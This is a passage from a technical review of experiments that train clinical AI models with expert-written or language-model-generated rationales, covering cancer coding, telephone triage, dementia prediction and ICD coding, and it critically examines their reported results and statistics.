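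| Training data | Base model: accuracy | Base model: macro F1 | Phrase-attention model: accuracy | Phrase-attention model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports + all 96,679 highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports + 94,176 highlights (sufficiency above 0.2) | 0.890 | 0.586 | 0.904 | 0.620 |
| Reports + 80,950 highlights (sufficiency above 0.817) | 0.888 | 0.580 | 0.904 | 0.610 |
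| Reports + 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Highlights raised the base model's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, while extra reports raised it by 1.8. Highlights helped the phrase-attention model more, raising its macro F1 by 0.020, compared with 0.028 for extra reports. The benefit of highlights relative to extra reports therefore differed greatly between the two models, even though they share most of their design.

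The second figure is also less certain than it looks. Metzner and colleagues give macro F1 a margin of error of 0.006 to 0.007, the value you would calculate for a simple proportion of 22,012 reports. But macro F1 is an average over cancer sites, and at least eight sites had fewer than ten test reports. For a site with five, one more correct answer changes its F1 by roughly 0.2 and the overall average by about 0.003. So the real margin must be wider, and the gap between 0.617 and 0.625 could easily be chance. The base model's gap between 0.571 and 0.611 is harder to attribute to chance, especially as its accuracy shows the same pattern.

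Metzner and colleagues tried to improve performance by discarding poor highlights. They scored each highlight for sufficiency, which measures whether the highlighted words alone reproduce the model's prediction, and kept only those above a threshold. Dropping the worst 2,503 highlights raised the base model's macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.586 but made almost no difference to the phrase-attention model. They also tried a stricter threshold, chosen to remove most of the highlights that led to wrong predictions, but the phrase-attention model then did slightly worse than with no filter. One possible reason is that a highlight scores well when the model can already classify it, so a strict filter may remove the examples the model could have learned most from.

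Highlights might also have helped more if the researchers had used them differently. In the preliminary tests, word labels lowered the base model's macro F1 from 0.547 to 0.525. Adding an attention layer guided by the highlights raised it to 0.573, compared with 0.562 when the highlights were used as extra examples. The phrase-attention model scored 0.592 with the extra examples, but it scored 0.582 without any highlights. Much of the difference between these versions therefore comes from the added attention layers, and it is unclear whether guiding attention would have been the better use of the highlights.

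### A few highlights, or nothing but highlights

In a second set of runs, the researchers added 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites. Overall performance mostly fell. The phrase-attention model's macro F1 was 0.583, 0.589 and 0.590, respectively, compared with 0.597 for reports alone.

The results for single sites were erratic. For thyroid cancer, the base model had an F1 score of zero without highlights, despite training on 1,500 thyroid reports. Its score was 0.226 with 100 highlights and 0.089 with 1,000. The phrase-attention model's thyroid score went from 0.307 to 0.180, then to 0.313 and 0.152. These swings look more like variation between training runs than an effect of the number of highlights.

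In these runs, which Metzner and colleagues call "low-resource", only the highlights were scarce; the models still had all 87,252 labelled reports. The theory predicts that highlights help most when labelled cases are scarce. To test that, researchers would have to cut the number of reports and keep the highlights.

Another experiment measured how much information the highlights contain. The researchers trained models on highlights alone, on reports with the highlighted words removed, and on full reports, then tested all of them on full reports. The phrase-attention model reached an accuracy of 0.780 when trained on highlights alone and 0.900 when trained on full reports. Removing the highlighted words, which an expert had considered decisive, from the training reports left accuracy at 0.900 but lowered macro F1 from 0.597 to 0.579, which suggests that the words mattered more for rare cancers.

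The models could already get most of the same information from the rest of the report, which helps explain why the highlights added so little. The experts did not necessarily highlight the wrong words, since a report may state the evidence more than once.

Highlights had a small effect on what the models attended to. For 2,446 test reports with highlights, the researchers checked how many highlighted words were among those the phrase-attention model weighted most heavily. The overlap was greatest after training on reports and highlights together. Extra reports produced a similar overlap for single-word weights but a smaller one for phrase weights. Attention weights are a disputed measure of what a model relies on, as Metzner and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is mainly about plausibility.

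The overlap was also higher when the model's prediction was correct, whatever it had trained on. This is some evidence that explanations closer to an expert's go with correct diagnoses. It is also to be expected, because each highlight marks the evidence for the correct site, and a model that predicts a different site will probably give weight to other words. A clinician using the model would have no expert highlight to compare its explanation with.

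### Was the comparison fair to highlights?

One advantage of the extra reports in this experiment was their length. Metzner and colleagues used equal numbers of highlights and extra reports, but the average report had about forty times as much text as the average highlight. The 96,679 highlights contain about 1.3 million words, while the same number of average-length reports contains about 56 million. About 17% of the training highlights, and half of those for prostate cancer, were only one or two words long.

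The other advantage of the extra reports was probably that they were more like the test reports. The original training reports were all cases in which a specialist had overruled the coding software, so they were not typical. Most of the test reports were a random sample of all the registries' reports. The extra training reports seem to have come from the same pool, although the researchers matched them to the highlights by cancer site. New Jersey supplied 83% of the original training reports but only 49% of the test reports, so randomly chosen extra reports may also have included more from Louisiana and Utah.

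In that case, some of the benefit of the extra reports came from making the training data more like the test data, which highlights on the old reports could not do. A stricter comparison would have used extra reports from the same quality-control process. The experiment still answers a practical question, because a registry wanting a more accurate model could choose to label ordinary reports. But it probably understates the benefit of highlighting a report relative to adding another of the same kind.

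### Nurses' reasons in telephone triage

In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan and colleagues trained a model to write rationales, using records of about 171,000 calls to Alberta's telephone health line. Nurses on the line note a caller's symptoms and recommend one of twelve courses of action, called dispositions, from home care to calling an ambulance. The most common disposition accounted for 33,633 of the training calls and the rarest for 239, so the researchers relied mainly on macro F1, which gives every disposition equal weight.

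The nurses' own rationales are mostly lines from a triage protocol. For one caller with earache, the nurse had recorded that the pain was moderate, or severe and inadequately treated, followed by "yes". The researchers made two other versions of these rationales. For the first, the language model Qwen-3-8B turned the nurse's line into a grammatical sentence without adding anything. For the second, they gave a language model the call notes and the correct disposition and had it write a new explanation. For the earache, the model cited the absence of fever and recommended evaluation to "prevent complications and ensure appropriate treatment", a phrase that would fit almost any call.

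Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns only to write the rationale from the nurse's notes. In the second, it learns both to predict the disposition from the notes and to write a rationale from the notes and a given disposition. At the start of this stage, the given disposition is always correct. After 5% of the training steps, the researchers begin to replace it with the model's prediction, and by about 60% of the way through they do so in 90% of cases.

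Hasan and colleagues compared Reason2Decide with label-only training and with the separate-task method of Hsieh and colleagues. With a model of 250 million parameters, macro F1 was 57.1 for labels alone, 54.5 for separate tasks and 59.9 for Reason2Decide. With 77 million parameters, the scores were 52.7, 52.1 and 55.9. The largest model, with 800 million parameters, scored 56.9, 59.4 and 60.6, but its label-only results varied too much to give a useful baseline, with a standard deviation of 7.2 over three runs. In the two smaller models, Reason2Decide scored about three points higher than label-only training, while training on rationales as a separate task made little difference or lowered the score.

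The model's exposure to its own predictions seems to account for most of the gain. When the researchers left this out of the 250-million-parameter version, macro F1 fell from 59.9 to 57.3, almost the same as with labels alone. Leaving out the first stage lowered it to 58.3. This is a little surprising, because the model predicts the disposition before it writes the rationale. Training with Reason2Decide also takes longer than training on labels alone. A comparison with a label-only model given an equally long first stage, perhaps spent learning to continue the nurses' notes, would have shown how much of the gain came from the rationales.

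The gains outside triage were smaller. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, Reason2Decide beat label-only training by 2.8 points in the smallest model and by less than one point in the other two. The researchers also used BioASQ, but it has only 82 test questions, so one answer changes accuracy by more than a percentage point.

All the full-scale triage results come from rationales written by a language model. Hasan and colleagues compared the three kinds of rationale only in the smallest model, with 12% of the data. Label-only training scored 48.8 in this setting.

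| Rationales | Separate tasks: macro F1 | Reason2Decide: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 49.7 | 50.1 |
| Written by nurses | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| Written by nurses, edited by a language model | 47.5 | 51.1 |

Training on the nurses' rationales gave slightly better results than training on the model's in Reason2Decide, and slightly worse results with separate tasks. Neither difference is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 1.0 for Reason2Decide and 2.1 for separate tasks. Reason2Decide always used model-written rationales in its first stage, so no version of it was trained only on nurses' rationales. The researchers conclude that model-written rationales could replace human ones in that stage. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing with a version that used nurses' rationales there.

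### Making the reason sufficient for the decision

Reason2Decide is trained to write the rationale for the correct disposition even when it predicts the wrong one. In *Reason2Decide-C*, Hasan, Babiker and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this mismatch with two changes to the second stage. They used model-written rationales for all of their triage training.

The first change has the model explain its own predicted disposition mainly when its confidence is above a recent average, and the correct disposition otherwise. The second change, called cycle consistency, gives the model its rationale without the nurse's notes and requires it to recover the disposition that the rationale was meant to support. If it can't, training adjusts both how the model writes rationales and how it reads them. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step that would block the adjustment to the writing, so the researchers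 feed back weighted mixtures of likely words instead of finished text.

Accuracy hardly changed. In the 250-million-parameter model, macro F1 went from 59.9 to 60.3. But the model chose the same disposition from the rationale alone as from the notes in 86% of calls, up from 45%, and chose the correct disposition from the rationale alone in 59%, up from 38%. Hasan and colleagues call the first measure consistency and the second sufficiency. Their sufficiency differs from the measure that Metzner and colleagues used, which compares probabilities and ignores the correct answer.

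These gains partly reflect how the researchers measured them. The original Reason2Decide was never trained to predict a disposition from a rationale alone, but the new version was. When the researchers gave both models the reference rationales, the original recovered the correct disposition only 47% of the time, compared with 83% for the new one. The problem is more obvious on DDXPlus, a set of structured diagnostic cases, where the original model had a macro F1 of 99.5 but could recover the diagnosis from a reference rationale in fewer than 3% of cases. The original model has not learned to read rationales, so the test is a poor measure of how good its own rationales are.

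Cycle consistency barely changed ratings of the rationales. The researchers had Qwen-3-8B rate, from 1 to 5, how well each rationale supported the predicted disposition. The average was 4.87 with cycle consistency and 4.88 without it, although consistency differed by 35 percentage points. A larger Qwen model's averages were 4.48 and 4.47. Cycle consistency seems to have mainly taught the model to extract dispositions from its own rationales, perhaps from cues in the wording, without improving how well the rationales supported them. Qwen-3-8B's ratings may be biased towards text in its own style, since it also wrote the training rationales.

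Hasan and colleagues argue that a rationale which supports a different disposition from the one predicted could mislead a nurse or undermine her trust. But such a mismatch can also alert her to an error. In the 250-million-parameter version of the new model, the disposition the model inferred from its rationale was wrong in 40.6% of calls and differed from the predicted disposition in only 13.7%. So in at least 26.9% of calls, the two dispositions matched and were both wrong. A nurse who checked only whether the rationale matched the prediction would miss these errors. She might still notice that the rationale did not fit the caller, but no clinicians evaluated the rationales, so nobody knows how often that would happen.

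### Reasons from case reports and diagnostic criteria

*MedCaseReasoning* (2025) takes clinicians' reasoning from published case reports, so clinicians don't have to write anything new. A language model is instructed to turn each report into a teaching case with three parts: the information a student would see first, the diagnostic reasoning as numbered points, and a final diagnosis that names a single disease. The model must not invent or embellish facts, or fill gaps in the report.

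This procedure protects against made-up findings but not against hindsight, because the language model, like the doctors, already has the diagnosis. It may drop even the dead ends that the doctors did report, since they don't lead to the final diagnosis. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on such cases would also need to train a second one on the same cases and diagnoses, but without the reasons, to tell whether an improvement came from the reasons or simply from seeing more cases.

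The same difficulty affects the main results of Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*. They built their ConfiDx models by fine-tuning four language models, each with 70 billion parameters, on 17,057 hospital notes covering twelve diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. Half of the notes in the full set lacked enough evidence for a definite diagnosis, and the model had to recognise this and explain what was uncertain.

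The researchers compiled diagnostic criteria by hand, and a group of language-model agents used them to annotate the notes with about three explanations each. Medical experts then verified the annotations. Expert knowledge therefore came from the criteria and the checking, not from clinicians writing explanations from scratch. This makes the explanations more standardised than a clinician's own, and probably much cheaper to produce.

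Before fine-tuning, the models diagnosed about 20% of test cases correctly. Fine-tuning raised that share by at least 68% in relative terms, so the smallest gain brought accuracy to only about a third. The models improved far more at recognising uncertainty, where the best original model scored 0.057 and the fine-tuned models scored between 0.594 and 0.658. Clinicians who rated the diagnostic explanations for correctness mostly gave the original models 2 or 3 out of 5 and the fine-tuned ones 3 or 4.

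Some of the benefit carried over to new diseases and another hospital system, so the fine-tuned models had learned more than the typical wording of twelve diseases at one hospital. On diseases absent from the training notes, diagnostic accuracy was between 0.263 and 0.294, which was 28% to 42% higher than the original models' accuracy. On notes from the other hospital system, accuracy rose by 0.16 to 0.19.

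These comparisons were between models trained on diagnoses, explanations and uncertainty labels and models trained on none of them. They show that training on all three together helps, but not what the explanations contributed. Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggests that much of the improvement on uncertainty came from training on many examples of the task. With 10% of the training data, a fine-tuned model scored 0.147 for recognising uncertainty. When the researchers kept 10% of the original notes but augmented them until the training set was back to its original size, the score was 0.533. Diagnostic accuracy changed much less, from 0.239 to 0.278. The models needed many training examples to learn when to declare a case uncertain, but the examples didn't have to come from many different patients.

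Experts who worked with ConfiDx did 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty than those who worked alone, and 26% better at explaining it. These figures don't show whether the experts made more correct diagnoses.

### Accuracy per hour of clinicians' work

Metzner and colleagues report no annotation times, so their results don't give accuracy per hour directly. It is possible, though, to estimate how quick highlighting would have to be for it to pay. Let $t$ be the time needed to label a report and $h$ the additional time needed to highlight it. The hours spent on 96,679 highlights could have bought $96{,}679\times h/t$ more labelled reports. If the gain from extra reports were proportional to their number, highlights would break even at

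$$\frac{h}{t}=\frac{\text{gain from 96,679 highlights}}{\text{gain from 96,679 reports}}$$

For macro F1, this is 0.004/0.044, or 9%, in the base model, and 0.020/0.028, or 71%, in the phrase-attention model. If labelling a report takes five minutes, a highlight would have to take less than 27 seconds for the base model and less than about three and a half minutes for the phrase-attention model. Both limits are probably too high, because the first few thousand extra reports usually help more than the last few thousand.

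The film-review timings of Zaidan and colleagues suggest that highlighting is seldom this quick. For three of their four annotators, $h/t$ was between 0.6 and 1.4. Only the fastest of them would have broken even, and only with the phrase-attention model. Highlighting may be quicker for pathology reports. The registry specialists had already found the evidence when they decided that the software was wrong, so marking it may have taken only seconds.

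But labels cost even less, because registrars code cancers anyway. Metzner and colleagues drew their test reports from a pool of 1,572,346, and a registry with that many coded reports can add training cases without paying anyone to annotate them. Metzner and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more reports if the goal is accuracy, and highlighting existing ones only when no more are available. They also agree with Zaidan and colleagues that annotators who highlight reports should do so while assigning the label.

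The triage data look more favourable to rationales. Label-only training scored 48.8 with the 12% sample (roughly 20,500 calls) and 52.7 with all 171,000 calls. More than eight times as many labels added 3.9 points, while nurses' rationales on the small sample added 2.0. If every doubling of the labels adds the same amount, the rationales helped as much as nearly tripling the number of labelled calls would have. This is a rough estimate from a few runs of one small model, and some of the gain may come from Reason2Decide's longer training rather than from the rationales.

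It is not clear why triage and cancer coding differ so much. A nurse's rationale may be unusually informative because it is often the line of the protocol that determines the disposition. The triage model also learned to write the rationale, which avoids the problem of training a classifier on fragments and then using it on full reports.

On the same triage sample, model-written rationales added 1.3 points, about two thirds of the gain from the nurses' rationales, and required no work from nurses. The remaining 0.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The nurses had already recorded their reasons as part of the protocol, so using them took no extra work, but paying nurses to write new ones would be hard to justify on this evidence.

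Paying for rationales makes more sense where there are no more cases to label. The registries' pool of more than 1.5 million reports had only 181 for cancer of the trachea and 55 for cancer of the placenta. Metzner and colleagues suggest highlighting reports of such rare cancers. But their runs with small numbers of highlights used only common cancer sites, so they did not test rationales on the cancers for which labels are hardest to get.

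## Training experiments with rationales generated by language models

Language models can write rationales for far more cases than any clinic could afford to annotate. In Li and colleagues' study of ICD coding, medical professionals marked evidence in 150 discharge summaries before the budget ran out, while Google's Gemini 2-Flash marked it in about 122,000. Developers usually give the language model the correct diagnosis along with the patient's record, so that the rationale doesn't support a wrong one. Rationales written this way are label-conditioned, and the experiments below differ mostly in how the trained model uses them.

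### Small models trained on GPT-4's reasoning

Kwon, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Clinical Reasoners*, used generated rationales because clinicians' annotations were too expensive. The task was to classify people as having Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition. They used 7,124 cases from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and kept another 428 from an Australian study for testing only. Each case briefly described the person's demographics and education, their score on a short test of memory and thinking, whether they carried the risk gene APOE4, and how much each brain region had shrunk on an MRI scan.

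The researchers gave GPT-4 each description with the correct diagnosis and had it write the reasoning that led to that diagnosis. They then trained smaller language models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, to write the rationale and then the diagnosis. The best text-only model, Llama 2, diagnosed 71.5% of the test cases correctly, compared with 68.4% for GPT-4 when its prompt contained two worked examples and it had to reason before answering. On the Australian cases, the three small text-only models scored between 66.1% and 70.0%, compared with 62.6% for GPT-4. The small models were also more accurate when trained with rationales than without them.

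Some of the paper's other comparisons are less informative. Networks that used only the MRI scans were right about half the time, but they had no test scores or genetic results, so their low accuracy is weak evidence about rationales. GPT-4's total accuracy rose by almost six points with reasoning, but only because it recognised more healthy people, and it missed more patients in both groups that needed care. With five examples without rationales, it recognised 90.8% of the people with Alzheimer's disease, 57.5% of those with mild impairment and 40.1% of the healthy people. With two examples that included rationales, the figures were 76.2%, 40.5% and 89.3%.

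Two radiologists rated 240 rationales that the models had written while making a diagnosis. In half of the cases, all five models in the comparison had made the correct diagnosis, and in the other half, all five had got it wrong. On five criteria, including medical correctness and helpfulness, nearly every average was above 4 out of 5, and the lowest was 3.45. The radiologists also rated rationales that GPT-4 had written for the same cases after being given the correct diagnosis. These were about as good as the rationales it wrote without the answer for the correctly diagnosed cases, but worse on every criterion for the misdiagnosed ones.

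Kwon and colleagues suspect that the doctors who made the original diagnoses had information missing from the descriptions, so GPT-4 had to justify diagnoses that the descriptions did not support. If so, label-conditioned rationales are worst for patients whose records point to the wrong diagnosis, and a training set made this way includes those patients too.

In a separate sample of 32 rationales from GPT-4's misdiagnoses, the radiologists found no medical error in 75%. Kwon and colleagues concluded that a wrong diagnosis need not come from a bad rationale, and that separating rationale writing from diagnosis might help. They didn't test the separation, but a later experiment on dementia did something close to it.

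### Predicting dementia five years ahead

Su and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict whether a person would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. Their data cover 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 developed dementia. The researchers chose up to four controls for each case, matched on sex and on the age at which the record ends. They cut off each case's record at least a year before the diagnosis. Each record lists earlier diseases, cognitive test results and lifestyle factors, with the person's age at the time of each. The average record has fewer than 18 entries, drawn from 1,167 possible ones.

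GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote the training rationales. It was given the record and the outcome and instructed to explain the outcome using only evidence in the record. The free version was a paragraph of six to eight sentences. The stepwise version identified the relevant events, weighed them and drew a conclusion. Su and colleagues trained 72 models from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the more reasoning-oriented Qwen3-8B, using three training-set sizes and four learning rates. They ran each trained model with seven ways of choosing the next token and tested all 504 configurations on the same 853 people.

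| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best ROC-AUC | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.332 |
| Free rationale, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 | 0.284 |
| Stepwise rationale, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 | 0.291 |

The rationale-first models had less than half of the label-only models' advantage over chance, which is a ROC-AUC of 0.5. The gap widened with more training data. Between 1,533 and 15,323 training cases, label-only models improved by about 0.064, from 0.707 to 0.771, while the free-rationale models gained 0.030 and the stepwise models almost nothing. Even with the smallest training set, the average label-only model ranked people better than the best rationale-first model of any size.

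Qwen3-8B, a reasoning-oriented model, predicted dementia better than Qwen2.5-7B when both were trained on labels alone (0.750 versus 0.719), but worse when both were trained on free rationales (0.587 versus 0.620).

Su and colleagues repeated the comparison once for cardiovascular disease, using Qwen3-8B with 1,533 training cases and settings fixed in advance. ROC-AUC was 0.669 with labels alone and 0.632 with a free rationale first. It was again lower with the rationale, but the drop was less than a third of the average drop for dementia.

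### Were the rationales themselves at fault?

Expert ratings give some evidence against an obvious explanation, that GPT-5.2 wrote bad rationales. Su and colleagues asked a clinical expert to rate a sample of them, and the average scores for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record were between 7.0 and 8.7, apparently out of ten. The expert found no invented symptoms or diagnoses. However, only one person did the rating, and the sample may have been very small. All the averages for male patients are multiples of one sixth, which would fit as few as six rationales.

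A more basic limit is that the expert judged whether the explanations were correct, so the ratings would not have shown whether the rationales cited risk factors that are just as common among people who stay well.

The researchers also put five worked examples, written by the newer GPT-5.4, into the prompts of models that they had not trained on the task. Mean ROC-AUC was 0.552 when these models gave a probability immediately, 0.563 when they reasoned first, and 0.648 when they reasoned first with the examples in the prompt. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the rationales contain useful information. But each example also included a patient record and a probability, which could have shown the models what a high-risk record looks like and how to use the scale. Without examples, Qwen3-8B never gave a probability above 0.35 when it reasoned first and always chose the most likely next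 token. Attributing the improvement to the rationales would require a comparison with the same five examples without their rationales.

Su and colleagues compared the best label-only model with the best free-rationale model and found 119 people whom the label-only model classified correctly and the free-rationale model did not. Of these, 77 were controls whom the free-rationale model had marked as future cases because of smoking, high body weight, raised blood fats or slightly weak test results. One would expect such errors from a model trained on rationales in which ordinary risk factors nearly always come before dementia.

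The other 42 developed dementia. The rationale-first model's rationales for them listed diabetes, depression or high blood pressure, then discounted these because the record contained no dementia code. No record could contain one, because the researchers had removed everything from the last year before diagnosis and the controls were never diagnosed. A missing code helps explain why someone stayed well but does little to explain why someone became ill. GPT-5.2 may therefore have mentioned it mostly in rationales for controls, which would have made it look like a sign of low risk in the training text.

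### The same rationale after the label

In the first version of their paper, from June 2026, Su and colleagues blamed a conflict between writing plausible rationales and predicting accurately. A plausible rationale tells a coherent story about one patient, whereas prediction depends on what distinguishes future cases from controls, and they argued that training on rationales made the model worse at telling the two groups apart. They added that the label made up less than 2% of the training text.

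In the October revision, Su and colleagues tested that explanation by training both models again with the same free rationales, but with the label before the rationale. The table also gives PR-AUC, which summarises how many of the people a model ranks as high-risk develop dementia. Ranking people at random would score about 0.22.

| Training target | Qwen2.5-7B: ROC-AUC | Qwen2.5-7B: PR-AUC | Qwen3-8B: ROC-AUC | Qwen3-8B: PR-AUC |
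|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.473 | 0.771 | 0.516 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.390 | 0.676 | 0.404 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.567 | 0.788 | 0.505 |

Label-first training recovered all of the ROC-AUC that rationale-first training had lost, and all or nearly all of the PR-AUC. Both used the same rationales, and the label made up the same small share of the text, so neither the rationales nor the label's small share can explain the loss by itself. The June explanation therefore needs narrowing, because learning to write plausible rationales did no visible harm unless the prediction had to depend on one.

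In October, the researchers instead pointed to the mismatch between training and use. GPT-5.2 was given the outcome before it wrote each rationale, so a model that predicts the label and then explains it follows the same order.

This explanation combines two possible causes: the rationales were written with knowledge of the outcome, and predictions may get worse whenever they depend on text the model has just written, whoever supplied the training examples. Su and colleagues could separate these causes by having GPT-5.2 write rationales without seeing the outcome, then training rationale-first models on them. If performance recovered, hindsight would be the main problem; otherwise, developers would do better to avoid rationale-first training for this kind of task.

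Order also mattered in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments outside medicine, where models did better when trained to give the label before the rationale. But GPT-2 still did better with rationale-first training than with training on labels alone, so rationale-first training can help even when label-first training helps more.

The advantage of label-first over label-only training is less clear in the dementia experiment. Its ROC-AUC was higher by 0.032 and 0.017, but for Qwen3-8B its PR-AUC was slightly lower. Even a real gain might have little to do with the rationales' medical content. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models that screen prompts for safety, lists three possible sources of a gain from a rationale after the label: what it says, whether it agrees with the label, and the length of the training text. Wadhwa and colleagues tested length by putting meaningless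 tokens before the label. This improved on label-only training, but less than real rationales did, and the benefit levelled off after about eleven tokens. Repeating the dementia experiment with shuffled rationales after the label would show whether their content matters there.

### How much the dementia experiment can support

The 504 configurations make the evidence look stronger than it is. Su and colleagues report a P value of about 10⁻⁵² for the difference between label-only and free-rationale training, but that calculation treats 168 pairs of configurations as independent. Each set of seven pairs comes from the same two trained models, and every pair was tested on the same 853 people, so the evidence is closer to 24 pairs of models and one test group.

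The test group is also fairly small, with 189 people who developed dementia, judging from the error counts. For a group this size, the standard formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.04 for a ROC-AUC of about 0.78, and the margin for a difference between two models is probably similar. The advantage of label-first over rationale-first order is comfortably larger than that, at 0.076 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.112 for Qwen3-8B. The gap of 0.044 between label-only and rationale-first training for Qwen2.5-7B is borderline, and the cardiovascular gap of 0.037 could be due to chance.

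In the order test, the rationale-first version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.738, higher than any of the 168 free-rationale configurations in the main experiment, the best of which scored 0.698. Either the settings differed or results vary a good deal between training runs. In both cases, the main experiment's average loss of 0.130 is a poor guide to what another developer should expect.

Part of the loss may come from how the researchers scored the models. ROC-AUC measures ranking, and they ranked people by the probability that a model gave to dementia at the moment it wrote the label. By then, a rationale-first model has already written a rationale that more or less contains the conclusion, so people with quite different risks can all receive probabilities close to 0 or 1. This should affect yes-or-no decisions less, and on average the gap there was small, with the label-only models finding 25.6%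 of future cases and the free-rationale models 23.7%. The best models of each type differed more, with F1 scores of 0.602 for label-only and 0.436 for free-rationale, so the scoring method can't explain all of the loss.

The strongest reason for caution is that the results may depend on the task. No single entry in these records is enough to predict whether someone will develop dementia within five years, and Su and colleagues warn that the results may differ for diseases with clearer markers or fuller records. The experiment is good evidence that accurate-looking rationales can damage a model and that moving them after the label can prevent this, but it is weak evidence about how often such damage occurs in diagnosis.

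### An explanation that comes after the decision

When a model writes its label before its rationale, the rationale cannot have shaped the prediction. It may still mention the evidence that did, because the model produced both from the same record with the same parameters. But a clinician can't assume that it does, and editing the rationale would not change the prediction.

A label-first model will also write rationales for its wrong predictions, even though it trained only on rationales for correct ones. The best label-only model in the dementia experiment raised 26 false alarms and missed 98 future cases, so a label-first model with the same errors would write 124 such rationales. The expert rated GPT-5.2's training rationales, not the ones the trained models wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether these 124 would look weaker than the other 729.

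A hospital that wants only the prediction can skip the rationale, as it can with Hsieh and colleagues' separate tasks. The choice is harder for a hospital that wants an explanation it can check. Putting the rationale first at least lets the reasoning influence the answer, but in this experiment that influence probably made the answers worse.

### Generated highlights for hospital coding

Li and colleagues' ICD-coding study used extractive rationales, which leave less room for invention. Their dataset of experts' highlights, RD-IV-10, is also a better standard for judging generated rationales than the earlier MDACE. MDACE's annotators assigned new codes to each document, and on average only 37% of these matched the codes in the original hospital data. For RD-IV-10, the overlap is 93%. Its annotators also marked about 36 passages per document instead of 14, including indirect evidence such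 as medication. Its main weakness is coverage, since its 150 documents include only 989 of the 7,942 codes in the full collection.

The researchers compared three kinds of rationale with these highlights. The simplest came from entity linking, which matches disease names in the text to entries in a medical dictionary. The second kind came from language models, which were given a code and asked to find passages that supported it. The third kind consisted of the words that received the most attention in three standard coding models. The table shows agreement with the experts as F1 scores out of 100.

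| Source of highlights | Exact passages | Single words, wherever they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2-Flash | 21.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.6 | 35.0 |
| Attention in three coding models | 0.1 to 0.7 | 6.5 to 8.8 |

Gemini's highlights were the most plausible by this measure, and Llama 3.3, which a hospital can run on its own computers, was close behind. The attention scores are low partly because the researchers took the 200 most-attended tokens, while the experts marked only about 13 words per code. If the researchers took 200 tokens for each code separately, even a selection that included every marked word would score only about 12. But the best coding model still scored only 12.2 for single words when they took 50 tokens and tested on the 50 most common codes.

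Li and colleagues tested faithfulness only for the attention highlights. They kept the 200 most-attended tokens, between 11% and 16% of the text, and deleted the rest. The precision of PLM-ICD, the most modern of the three coding models, fell by about 10% on the common codes and 25% on the full set. So these tokens contained most of the information the model needed, even though they did not look much like an expert's evidence. None of the coding decisions were based on Gemini's more plausible highlights.

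Penalizing PLM-ICD during training for attention that differed from Gemini's highlights had little effect. Macro F1 fell from 68.2 to 67.9, and agreement with experts rose by about one point. Like the cancer registries' highlights, Gemini's seem to have added little to what the model could learn from the labels.

The alternative model, which marks phrases and attaches a code to each, agreed with experts much better but was less accurate, mainly on the less common of the 50 codes. It found more of the correct codes than PLM-ICD did (76.3% versus 68.8%), but a larger share of the codes it assigned were wrong (precision was 60.9% versus 67.6%). It may be assigning a code wherever one phrase looks like evidence, whereas a coder would weigh that phrase against the rest of the summary. A reader would see a sensible highlight beside many of these wrong codes.

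The study also suggests that a small amount of experts' time can improve Gemini's highlights. When the researchers added human-annotated examples from five documents per code to Gemini's prompt, its agreement with experts improved by 40% to 50% in relative terms on the five most common codes. Exact matches rose from 50.3 to 60.5 for high blood pressure, but only from 9.0 to 13.0 for long-term use of blood thinners. A phrase-marking model trained on the improved highlights also mostly agreed with experts a little better. These runs measured plausibility, so they don't show whether the better highlights would lead to more accurate coding.

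### Why Alzheimer's rationales helped in one experiment and hurt in another

In experiments on dementia, Kwon and colleagues and Su and colleagues both trained models of about seven billion parameters to write a label-conditioned rationale and then a label. Training with rationales raised accuracy in Kwon and colleagues' earlier experiment but lowered it in Su and colleagues' later one. The order of rationale and label cannot explain the difference, since it was the same in both experiments.

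Differences in the records probably explain much of it. Kwon and colleagues' descriptions came from people whose condition doctors had already assessed, and the findings bore directly on the diagnosis. The researchers converted the MRI measurements into words by comparing them with the average for each diagnosis. They called a region's shrinkage severe if its volume was below the midpoint between the averages for Alzheimer's disease and mild impairment. A rationale that cites severe shrinkage of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, therefore nearly states the diagnosis, and a trained model can write one without being given the diagnosis. In contrast, Su and colleagues' models had to predict a diagnosis at least a year away from a handful of past diseases and lifestyle factors.

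*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Large Language Models for Clinical Alzheimer’s Disease Assessment* (2026) fits this pattern to some extent. It uses patients' health records and reports gains from generating the reasoning before the prediction, but it assesses the disease across its stages rather than forecasting it years ahead. Health records can also be sparse, so whether the task is to diagnose present disease or predict future risk may matter as much as the amount of evidence.

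The models being trained also differed. Kwon and colleagues used models from 2022 and 2023, which may have had more to learn about medicine from GPT-4's explanations than the newer Qwen models had from GPT-5.2's. In Su and colleagues' experiment, rationales did more harm to the model that did better when trained on labels alone. This is only weak support for that explanation, because the experiment compared just two models.

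The studies also measured success differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Kwon and colleagues counted correct diagnoses among three groups of roughly equal size. Their models didn't have to rank people by risk, the task on which rationale-first training hurt Su and colleagues' models most. The telephone-triage model, which predicted the nurse's disposition before explaining it, was also scored by counting correct decisions, and its accuracy improved.

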